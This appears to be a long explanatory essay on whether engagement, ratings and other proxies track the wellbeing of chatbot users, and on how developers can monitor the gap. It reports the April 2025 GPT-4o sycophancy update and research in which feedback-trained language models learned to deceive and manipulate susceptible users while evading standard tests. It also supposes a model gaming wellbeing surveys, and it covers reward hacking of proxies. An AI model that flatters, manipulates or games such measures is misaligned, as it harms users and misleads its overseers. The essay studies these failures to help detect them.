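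People can prefer flattering advice even when it leads to worse outcomes. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that chatbots tended to go along with users even when those users described harmful or illegal behaviour, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). In their experiments, people who received sycophantic answers about a conflict with someone else became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

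Ratings and intended use therefore both rewarded the worse advice. The outcome measured was what people intended to do, not how their lives went afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer and reported the result in the title of their 2026 paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. According to Zhao and colleagues, however, their study found little evidence of change in broader psychological wellbeing.

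### Time spent with an assistant, and time without one

Recorded use is harder to test than ratings, because researchers can't easily make people use a product more than they want to. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the joint trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned people to type or use one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They asked participants about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

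In the October 2025 revision of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their condition. This is evidence against using engagement as a proxy for wellbeing, but it does not show that heavier use caused harm, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use.

The absence of effects from the assigned conditions is also weaker evidence than in the trial of warmer models. With 981 people in three equal groups of 327, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is roughly

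1.96 × √(2/327) ≈ 0.15 SD

if the analysis makes no use of earlier answers. That is three times the margin around emotional health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A benefit or harm of 0.1 SD could easily have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI ran a parallel analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some of the users. The analysis related the content of their conversations to how they said they felt towards ChatGPT, a measure closer to a product rating than to a direct report of wellbeing.

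Taking an assistant away avoids the problem of forcing people to use it. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day gave up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from other devices. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

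Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely, met more people in person and felt better supported. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT. Their working hours, emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. Whether a tester found harm from use would therefore have depended on whether they asked about loneliness or only about general wellbeing.

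Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The two-week group now also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD each. In Anthropic's observational study, by contrast, people whose use had grown felt, if anything, slightly more capable.

Taking a break from AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the time people had spent with AI each day did not predict how much their loneliness fell. A developer who flagged users by daily minutes would therefore have missed the people a break helped most. Self-reported use was also unreliable. At the later follow-up, the two-week group said they were still using AI much less, but the records from the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference between the groups.

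The loneliness result needs replication. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. When a sample is small for the effect being studied, significant results tend to overstate the effect. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although reweighting the data to allow for this gave similar estimates. Participants knew which group they were in. The trial admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it excluded those who valued AI most.

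Two weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend using an assistant. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, and less contact with other people accounted for part of the link. The study was observational and only 439 of 1,182 people returned, so it supports the idea that chatbots displace human company but does not establish it.

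### Facebook and Twitter

Economists often measure what something is worth to people by the payment they demand to give it up. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested this measure in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) by paying randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Users typically demanded a substantial sum, yet those who left spent more time with family and friends and reported slightly higher wellbeing than those who stayed. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues later ran a much larger experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election and again found that people felt slightly better after leaving.

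The payments and the reports can both be accurate. Someone may want to keep Facebook for its news, or because all their friends use it, even if it makes them a little less happy. The payment then deserves some weight on a desire theory of wellbeing. People may also misjudge how they would feel without Facebook. The 2020 paper gives some support to this second explanation, because people put a lower price on Facebook after a month without it. For a developer, users' willingness to pay for a subscription therefore has the same weakness as their willingness to return.

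Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, showed Twitter users tweets selected by the platform's engagement-based ranking and tweets from a chronological feed. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for what users said they wanted to see. The researchers did not test whether the ranking made users' lives better or worse.

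### Trials in which people felt better

Other trials found that people reported greater wellbeing after talking to a chatbot. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared people who had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot about emotional topics with people who wrote about the same topics in a journal. Both groups began by writing a response, but only the chatbot group received replies. That group reported greater happiness afterwards, so the replies seem to have helped beyond the benefit of reflection. The trial measured momentary happiness. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the same kind of report also favoured the warmer model, but the benefit faded.

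De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. The relief recurred on successive days over a week. This is compatible with the finding that people become less lonely when they give up AI for two weeks, because a chatbot could relieve someone's loneliness tonight and also make them less likely to phone a friend tomorrow. Measuring loneliness only just before and after each conversation would miss that later effect.

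The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave it to adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, their self-reported symptoms had fallen more than those of people on a waiting list. Participants also used the chatbot a good deal and rated their bond with it highly, so both the usual proxies and the direct reports were favourable.

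The results of that trial are hard to apply to an ordinary assistant. Its participants had symptoms that could improve, whereas most people in a general sample are already reasonably well. Staff monitored the conversations. People on a waiting list also know they are receiving nothing, which can affect how they say they feel. Comparison with another activity is a more demanding test. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to either use a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, and found no significant overall effect on their social health.

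Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from the choice of comparison group. Chatbots look beneficial compared with a waiting list or keeping a journal, neutral compared with word games, and slightly harmful compared with two weeks of asking other people for help. Developers can compare a new version with the old one to learn whether it is better for users, but to support a claim that the product improves people's lives, they need to compare it with whatever people would do without it.

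### The trials side by side

In the last column, "no benefit found" means people's reports did not clearly change, and "harm found" means they got worse. An asterisk marks a trial whose outcome measure was a preference, rating or intention instead of wellbeing.

| Trial and comparison | Proxy | Direct report or other yardstick | Moved together? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues: warm or cold model | Engagingness rating rose | Emotional and social health level after four weeks | No | No benefit found |
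| Kirk and colleagues: emotional or policy topics | Likeability rating rose | Emotional health slightly lower | No | Small harm found, relative to policy topics |
| Luettgau and colleagues: personal problem or hobbies | More people followed advice | Wellbeing lower at first, level after two to three weeks | No | No lasting benefit found |
| Luettgau and colleagues: personalised or not | More people followed advice | Wellbeing slightly higher | Yes | Small benefit found |
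| Akbulut and colleagues: personalised or not* | Repeated use | Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness changed | Not a test of wellbeing | Neither benefit nor harm tested |
| Cheng and colleagues: sycophantic answers or not* | Ratings and intended reuse rose | Willingness to repair a conflict fell | No | Harm found, in intentions only |
| Fang and colleagues: voice and topic | Voluntary use, not randomised | Heavier users had worse outcomes; assigned conditions made no clear difference | No, but only as a correlation | No benefit found |
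| Zhao and colleagues: two weeks or one day without AI | Use of AI cut | Loneliness fell; broader wellbeing level | No | Small harm from use found, in loneliness only |
| Allcott and colleagues: leaving Facebook or staying | Payment demanded to leave | Wellbeing slightly higher after leaving | No | Small harm from use found |
| Milli and colleagues: ranked or chronological tweets* | Predicted engagement | Users did not prefer the political tweets selected | No | No benefit found, in preferences |
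| Heffner and colleagues: chatbot or journal | Taking part in the conversation | Momentary happiness higher | Yes | Short-term benefit found |
| De Freitas and colleagues: AI companion or other activities | Use of the companion | Loneliness lower after conversations | Yes | Short-term benefit found |
| Heinz and colleagues: Therabot or waiting list | Use and rated bond were high | Symptoms fell | Yes | Benefit found, in people with symptoms |
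| Guingrich and Graziano: companion chatbot or word games | Use of the chatbot | Social health level | No | No benefit found |

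## Watching for divergence after launch

Most of these trials lasted a few weeks and tested one fixed version of a product. After launch, a product keeps changing, and so do its users and the people who supply its content. A proxy that tracked reported wellbeing in March may no longer do so by September, so a developer needs to repeat the comparison for as long as it optimises the proxy.

Users may lose interest in a change or respond to it more over time. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 people in each group. One group saw a special page the first time they opened an updated application. The page affected how many pages people viewed in the first week, but it had no significant effect by the end of the third. Sigerson and colleagues give the slower example of Facebook, where people at first spent less time on the site when it began to send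 only relevant notifications, but after a year spent more time there than the comparison group. Such reversals are rare, but an effect that only doubles or fades also changes how much wellbeing a given rise in the proxy represents.

Suppliers of content adapt too, as publishers did when Facebook began to reward comments. People who write web pages could similarly adapt to an assistant that searches the web. The system also adapts if it retrains on its users' behaviour.

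### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade people to go to bed with short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly chose 10% of its users and raised the videos' ranking scores in their feeds between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

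About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign week, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time overall. The platform then stopped boosting the videos, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The boost had changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a user's daily feed.

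Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from people's responses to the reminders. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have liked them, so it had little earlier evidence of their interest. In the following weeks, these users' feeds contained a larger share of celebrity videos and of categories popular with the same viewers, such as games and anime. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender did not control, did not change.

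Random assignment makes the rise in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain. The researchers inferred from people's feeds that the recommender had learned, but did not observe its updates. Users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category, either because the recommender was choosing better videos or because the celebrities had made people like the platform more. The researchers had expected the largest response among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between users with more and less prior exposure were not statistically significant.

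Nobody asked the users how they slept or felt, so the experiment doesn't measure harm. It does show that a change meant to protect users may not protect them, and that developers should keep measuring after the change ends. A company that used minutes as its proxy would have counted the campaign as a success. Both groups also used the same recommender, so what it learned from the first group may have altered the second group's feeds and made the measured effect too small. To avoid this, a developer needs a comparison group whose version doesn't learn from everyone else's behaviour.

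### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them into one update. The April 2025 update included the reward signal from thumbs clicks and changes to how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI says in its second account that each change had looked beneficial on its own, and that the sycophancy may have come from combining them.

The evaluations and the A/B test had favoured the update, and only some expert testers had doubts. Testers commented on the model's tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, yet no test before launch tracked it.

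The A/B test was a poor reason to overrule the testers because one of its measures was thumbs feedback, which the update had also begun to reward. If training had taught the model to earn thumbs-ups through flattery, the test would have recorded this as an improvement.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, OpenAI said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

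Flattery is easy to notice, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a weekend was long enough to find the problem. A version that slowly made people lonelier might cause no unusual complaints in its first few days.

OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its launch process, and to block launches when testers' impressions are bad, even if A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users opt in to try models early. The first two measures might well have stopped the April update. But neither account mentions asking users about their own lives, and people who volunteer to try early versions may differ from other users.

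### A monitoring set-up

Before optimisation starts, the developer randomly selects a group of users and keeps them on the unoptimised version. They should still receive fixes for security problems and dangerous faults. A random share of new users should join them, because otherwise the group will soon contain only long-standing customers. Comparing this group with everyone else gives the combined effect of all the updates. To measure the effect of one release, the developer also delays it by perhaps three months for a second random group.

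Both groups have drawbacks. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that long experiments tie up a large share of a product's users and can delay further development. *SQR* (2018) observes that most long-term comparison groups end without anyone learning anything, and recommends them only where the objective is clear. The developer has a clear objective here, which is to learn whether optimising the proxy has left people better or worse off.

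The developer then surveys all the groups, including people who have since left, using the held-out measure. An alarm based on the answers gives the product team a reason to care about them, but deciding a few times a year whether to keep or withdraw a release puts far less optimisation pressure on the measure than training does.

The same survey provides a fresh estimate of the link between the proxy and people's reports. Checking the correlation is not enough. Suppose a new version flatters everyone, so that each user's average rating rises by one star while life satisfaction stays level. The correlation between the two is unchanged, because the people who gave higher ratings than others still do. But a four-star rating now goes with the life satisfaction that used to go with three stars. The tester should therefore fit

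*R* = *α* + *βP*

separately for each version and compare both coefficients. In this example *β* stays the same and *α* falls by *β*.

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to check whether proxies hold for individuals, averages and subgroups, and across periods or places. Meta used a proxy in four of the six reported applications, after adjustment where necessary, and rejected every candidate in the other two. These proxies stood in for outcomes such as purchases and scams, so the results provide little evidence about wellbeing, but they show that a large company can check proxies routinely and act when they fail.

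The software also checks whether the people with both measures resemble the whole population, and treats differences below 0.1 SD as negligible. That limit would be too loose for comparing respondents on two versions of an assistant. If one group's life satisfaction was 0.1 SD higher at the start, and people's first and second answers correlate at 0.7, the groups would still differ by about 0.07 SD at the follow-up. That difference is larger than many of the effects in the trials, so the analysis should adjust for the earlier answers.

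The developer also compares results by subgroup, such as the heaviest users, the youngest, and those with low life satisfaction at the start, and should choose these subgroups in advance. *PROXIMA* (2026), which tests whether a proxy points the wrong way in some subgroups, acknowledges that the answer depends on how the tester divides people up and that some reversals occur by chance. With ten separate subgroups, each tested at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 40%. Testing each at the 0.5% level brings this below 5% but requires about 70% more people in every subgroup.

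Finally, the developer writes down an alarm rule before any results arrive. The rule sets the smallest harm that matters, for example 0.05 SD, or about a tenth of a point of life satisfaction. The developer then applies it to the 95% interval for the release's effect on reported wellbeing.

| Interval for the effect | Action |
|---|---|
| Lies wholly above −0.05 SD | Keep the release |
| Reaches −0.05 SD or lower, but includes zero | Pause the rollout and survey more people |
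| Reaches −0.05 SD or lower, and lies wholly below zero | Withdraw the release |

With 6,300 people in each group, the interval extends about 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate. A release that lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD has a 2.5% chance of passing, and a release with no effect has an 80% chance. A developer that makes 12 such no-effect releases a year would pause or withdraw two or three of them on average.

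A more familiar rule is to act only when wellbeing falls by a statistically significant amount. Under that rule, a harmful release is more likely to pass if the survey is small. With 500 people in each group, a release that lowered wellbeing by 0.05 SD would pass almost nine times in ten, whereas it would hardly ever pass under the interval rule.

A rule that tests each release separately does not catch small harms that accumulate across releases. A release that lowers wellbeing by 0.01 SD has about a 60% chance of passing, and ten such releases would lower it by 0.1 SD. The developer therefore also needs to apply the rule when comparing the frozen group with people using the current version.

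The survey will take weeks to trigger an alarm, which is too slow for a fault like the one in GPT-4o. To catch such faults, the developer also needs quick tests for known bad behaviours and testers with the authority to delay a launch.

### How many people to ask

The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²,

where *δ* is the effect in SDs, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For *δ* = 0.05 this gives about 6,300.

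Using each person's earlier answer as a baseline multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the two answers. If *ρ* is 0.7, the developer needs about 3,200 people per group. A single life satisfaction question may have a lower correlation. Krueger and Schkade found 0.59 over two weeks, which would raise the number to about 4,100 per group.

These figures count respondents, and a baseline requires each respondent to complete two surveys. If 30% of those invited complete the first survey and 70% of them complete the second, getting 3,200 complete pairs per group requires about 15,200 invitations per group. The groups don't have to be the same size. If the developer surveys a very large number of people on the current version, the frozen group needs only about 3,100 respondents, or 1,600 with the baseline.

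Most small developers can't get this many respondents. With 1,000 in each group, the smallest effect they could detect with 80% power is about 0.13 SD, or 0.09 SD if they adjust for baseline scores. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional conversations lowered emotional health by 0.06 SD, which a small developer would probably miss.

A small developer could compare the frozen version with the current one once a year instead of testing each release, or agree with other developers to make similar changes, ask the same questions and pool the answers. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) describes how to combine a noisy measurement of the outcome with the proxy's prediction. The method relies on past experiments, which a small developer may not have, to show how well the proxy works, and the paper recommends larger experiments when the proxy is poor. If none of this is possible,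 the developer should optimise less and avoid claiming that its product has no effect on wellbeing.

Averages are also a poor way to find rare harms, even for a large company. If a release lowers the wellbeing of 1% of users by one SD and affects no one else, the average falls by 0.01 SD, and detecting that takes about 157,000 people per group. Counting people with low scores takes a smaller sample. If the harm raises the share who rate their life satisfaction at 4 or lower from 5% to 6%, about 8,200 people per group is enough.

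Ordinary surveys can't detect even rarer harms. A harm to one user in 10,000 would probably affect nobody in a group of 6,300, but it would affect 50,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. To find such cases, a developer has to read complaints, investigate serious incidents and give clinicians and families a way to report harm.

### Limiting how far optimisation can go

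Monitoring detects harm only after some users have suffered it, so the developer should also limit what optimisation can do to the system. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show how such a limit can protect the true goal. They start from a base version whose proxy and true goal are correlated across the situations it meets and the actions it takes. As in extremal Goodhart, this correlation can fail in situations that the base version rarely met. In their traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. The optimised system parked self-driving cars on the slip roads, which sped up motorway traffic but kept the cars behind them from ever arriving.

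They prove that, with both gains in SDs,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²)],

where *χ*² measures how far the system's actions, and the situations they lead to, have moved from those of the base version. Take *r* = 0.7 and a proxy gain of 0.5. If *χ*² is 0.3, the true gain is at least 0.16. If the system had to move further to achieve the same proxy gain, so that *χ*² is 1, the bound is −0.31 and harm is possible. With a weaker proxy, *r* = 0.3, the bound is already below zero at a *χ*² of 0.3.

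Penalising the system for high *χ*² worked well in their simulations. In a language-model experiment, where a larger reward model stood in for the true goal, the base version scored 16.37. Optimising without a limit lowered the score to 9.16, while optimising with the best limit raised it to 16.94. In a simulation of insulin treatment, limiting changes to each action was not enough, because slightly smaller doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. An assistant might similarly make each reply only a little warmer and still change how someone spends their evenings.

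This result is difficult to apply to wellbeing for two reasons. The formula needs the correlation *r* across individual situations and actions, but people report on their lives as a whole, so a developer would largely have to guess *r*. Laidlaw and colleagues also picked the best limit by looking at the true score, whereas a developer would have to pick it using direct reports. Those reports would then no longer be held out, so the developer would need a different measure for the final check.

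In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) more cautiously train the system to do as well as possible under the least favourable goal that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They report better worst-case results in five simulated environments. Any such limit also has a drawback, since the most helpful behaviour may be something the base version never does.

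### Choosing measures that are harder to game

Using several proxies at once makes it harder to raise one at the expense of everything else. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, argues that even a crude measure of a neglected outcome can help, because leaving the outcome out gives it a weight of zero. But adding measures achieves little if the same trick raises them all. His example is testing pupils in more subjects when they cheat on tests. Similarly, flattery can raise thumbs ratings, star ratings and side-by-side preference scores, so a developer would do better to add a different kind of measure, such as time with friends. Each addition also makes the combined score harder to explain, and the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted generally preferred simple measures, because people stop trusting a score when nobody can explain why it changed.

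Keeping a measure secret becomes less effective as people work out what earns the reward, so Manheim considers secrecy most useful for a measure that is used once and then replaced, like an exam paper. He also suggests choosing the weights at random or after the measurement period has ended, though this slows feedback and makes the measure seem less fair.

These methods can restrain publishers and product teams, but keeping the score's formula secret does little to restrain a system trained on it, because training still rewards whatever answers raise the score. Changing the survey questions also prevents comparison over time, so a developer should keep the life satisfaction question fixed and rotate the questions about particular harms.

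A developer can also treat the proxy as a minimum standard instead of something to maximise. This reduces optimisation pressure, but people may then aim for the limit. Manheim cites the cap on airline crews' working hours, which led airlines to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. A product team that is permitted a loss of 0.05 SD might likewise make changes that bring the loss close to that limit.

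Outside auditors can make it harder for a developer to ignore its own alarm. They should receive the alarm rule before the release, and later check who was in each group, how many people answered and whether the developer followed the rule. Giving them individual answers creates a privacy risk, so they may have to work on the developer's computers. Auditors also cost money. An auditor whom the developer can dismiss has a reason to be lenient, so the contract should allow the auditor to publish the result without the developer's approval.

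## Deciding which is wrong when proxy and reports disagree

When an alarm goes off, the developer knows that the proxy and reported wellbeing have diverged, but not why. The proxy may have stopped tracking wellbeing. The reports may have become misleading because people inflate them, the system influences them, or people have got used to a bad situation. Both measures may also be accurate, with users better off in one way and worse off in another.

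A tester should usually suspect the proxy first, because the developer has been optimising it and not the reports. A similar measure that earns no reward can confirm the suspicion, as measles vaccinations did for DTP3. Suppose a developer trains on thumbs-up clicks and also records how often independent checkers find the answers correct and useful, but doesn't train on the checkers' scores. If thumbs-ups rise by 0.2 SD while the checkers' scores stay level, the system has probably learned to earn clicks. If both rise and reported wellbeing doesn't, the product may have improved, and the tester has to examine the reports more closely.

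### When people have a reason to inflate their answers

Online marketplaces have years of data on how honest opinions change once something depends on them. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a site where employers hire freelancers and rate them from one to five stars. The share of perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

Ratings might have risen because employers became more satisfied, so the researchers compared the stars with two other measures, one of which was the written comments. They trained a model to predict star ratings from early comments, then applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings rose much less than the real ones, and the researchers attribute more than half of the rise to lower standards. Employers who called a worker's performance "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The exact share is uncertain,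 since *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, put it at 35% to 45% or more.

The other measure was a private rating, which the site added alongside the public one and at first showed to nobody else. Over ten months, the average private rating fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4% gave at least four stars in public.

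The site then began to publish the private ratings, averaged in batches so that workers couldn't normally tell who had given which. Private ratings immediately began to rise, though the written comments changed little. Fear of angering a worker can't easily explain the rise, so many employers were probably being kind. Kind ratings also lead to more kind ratings, because once nearly everyone has five stars, a four-star rating does a worker real harm and fewer employers are willing to give one.

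People usually have nobody to protect when they report on their own lives. That could change if users learned that low life satisfaction scores might lead a company to withdraw a chatbot they love. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) cites a paper that likens the effect of an update on heavily dependent users to losing a loved one. Such users would have a good reason to overstate their life satisfaction, for example by answering 8 instead of 6.

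A developer can measure this with a small experiment. It tells a random half of respondents that their answers will influence the product and the other half that they won't, and it keeps both promises. Then

inflation = average answer with consequences − average answer without.

People add about 0.3 points when their answers count if the average is 7.3 in that half and 7.0 in the other. With 2,000 people in each half and an SD of 2 points, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.12.

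Different wording can help too. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) reports a randomised trial on a labour marketplace in which answer options such as "the best I have ever hired" significantly reduced inflated ratings. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) found that ratings on new questions did not generally inflate during a test, but clients who rated many workers gave higher ratings over time, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings. A wellbeing survey has no obvious equivalent of "the best I have ever hired", so it is safer to keep the answers out of product decisions and to avoid asking the same people too often.

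### Honest answers to a question that is too narrow

A report can also fail as a target even when everyone answers truthfully. Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball made this argument about national wellbeing indexes in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, a passage they cut from a published paper that now appears on Kimball's blog. Life satisfaction may be a good proxy for overall wellbeing today and still give some parts of life too little weight. A government that tried to maximise it on a fixed budget would then spend too little on those parts, even without bad intent. They suggest that education, foreign aid and basic income support could be underfunded in this way.

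Say that only two goods matter, companionship *c* and skill *s*. People care about both equally, but companionship counts for more when they answer the survey:

*W* = 0.5*c* + 0.5*s* and *R* = 0.7*c* + 0.3*s*.

An update that raises companionship by 0.3 and lowers skill by 0.5 raises reported wellbeing by 0.06 (0.21 − 0.15) but lowers actual wellbeing by 0.10 (0.15 − 0.25). Some change like this exists whenever the two sets of weights are not proportional, and a system that searches widely enough may find it.

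The evidence that the weights do differ comes from people's choices. In a 2012 study by Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones, people were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to expect that option to make them happier or more satisfied. The choices were hypothetical, and people may choose badly. But if they knowingly give up some satisfaction for money, an assistant that raises their income without changing their life satisfaction has given them something they wanted, and the proxy and the reports would both be right.

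To test for this, a developer can describe the two outcomes to users and ask which they would choose and which would leave them more satisfied. The questions should cover their lives as a whole, because Parfit's addict would choose the next dose if asked only about that. The developer should ask again after users have lived with both outcomes, since Facebook users who spent a month away put a lower price on their accounts afterwards. People who still choose the less satisfying option probably want something other than satisfaction.

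### When the system influences the answers

Ratings are least reliable when the system being rated has learned how to change them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes small language models trained to earn positive feedback from simulated users. The models learned to deceive users and encourage harmful wishes when this earned approval. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the models became manipulative in subtler ways.

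The users were simulated, and the researchers admit that some of their feedback was unrealistic, so the experiment shows what training can do rather than how often it happens. The 2% result should still worry a tester, because if manipulation raised those users' ratings by a full SD, the average would rise by only 0.02 SD, and detecting that takes about 39,000 people in each group. The tester would have to identify in advance the users likely to be susceptible and examine them separately.

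In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, about one conversation in 1,300 showed the potential for severely distorted beliefs, and one in 6,000 for severely distorted actions.

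To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received more thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on the distortion, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, probably because they didn't know that Claude had misled them.

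These comparisons have weaknesses. People who click a rating button aren't typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. Expressions of regret also helped to identify the distorted actions, so the low ratings for them partly reflect how they were selected. In a further test with 360 artificial prompts, Sharma and colleagues selected answers using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much. Such a reward model therefore seems less risky than raw clicks, but it gives little protection.

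Both studies concern opinions of a product, and it isn't obvious that they apply to reports about a person's life. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warmer model raised ratings but did not change emotional health.

Other evidence suggests that a system can change what people report about their lives, including how they judge themselves and those around them. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers changed people's view of their own conduct as well as their ratings. The shift was about one point after a conversation about a real conflict. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people how hard it would be to make someone they knew understand their situation. In their longest experiment,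 as Ruan and colleagues summarise it, people who had used a more sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were less satisfied with their contact with other people.

None of these systems had been trained to raise life satisfaction scores. The stable scores in the trial by Kirk and colleagues are reassuring about a held-out measure, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if a developer rewarded a system for raising the same score. A model could learn to bring up a user's recent successes on the day of the survey, or to suggest that other people's lives are worse.

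### Adaptation and Sen's objection

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has argued since the 1980s that contentment is a poor guide to how well deprived people are living. Someone who has been poor or oppressed for many years may stop wanting what they have no hope of getting and learn to take pleasure in small things. When asked how satisfied they are, they compare their life with what they have come to expect and give a fairly high number. A government that relied on such numbers would overlook the people who most needed help. Sen would instead look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can be well nourished, read, and appear in public without shame.

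In *Health: perception versus observation* (2002), Sen compared two Indian states. People in Kerala lived much longer than people in Bihar, yet they reported far more illness. He attributed this to Kerala's better schools and health services, which taught people to recognise illness and expect treatment. Long-term users of an AI assistant might instead become less likely to notice what they have lost. A person who hasn't written a difficult letter alone for five years may no longer miss being able to, and may sincerely report that life is fine.

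How much people adapt is partly an empirical question. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) found that lottery winners were hardly happier than their neighbours, and that people paralysed in accidents were less happy than others but still above the midpoint of the scale. The study covered only a few dozen people and measured their happiness only once. Research that follows the same people for years has found less adaptation, at least to disability. Lucas (2007) found that the onset of disability lowered life satisfaction by 0.40 to 1.27 SD in German and British data, with little recovery afterwards. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) estimated from British data that people recovered about 30% to 50% of the loss.

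The evidence on income is mixed. In a German panel, Di Tella, Haisken-DeNew and MacCulloch (2010) found that people adapted to higher incomes within four years. But Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later. So a tester can't assume that reported satisfaction has returned to its earlier level after a change in income, or that it hasn't.

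A simple model shows the difficulty. If expectations close a share *k* of the gap between themselves and reality each year, the part of an effect still visible in people's reports after *t* years is

(1 − *k*)ᵗ.

If *k* is 0.2, about half of the effect is gone after three years, even if people's circumstances haven't changed. The numbers look the same whether people feel better or have merely come to expect less.

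Outsiders should not conclude that they can overrule people's reports of their own wellbeing. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) prompted 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people to record their moods over a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy group, who had expected dialysis to make people much more miserable. Outsiders tend to think about what a patient has lost and forget the rest of the patient's day. Many disabled people also object, with reason, to having their satisfaction treated as a symptom.

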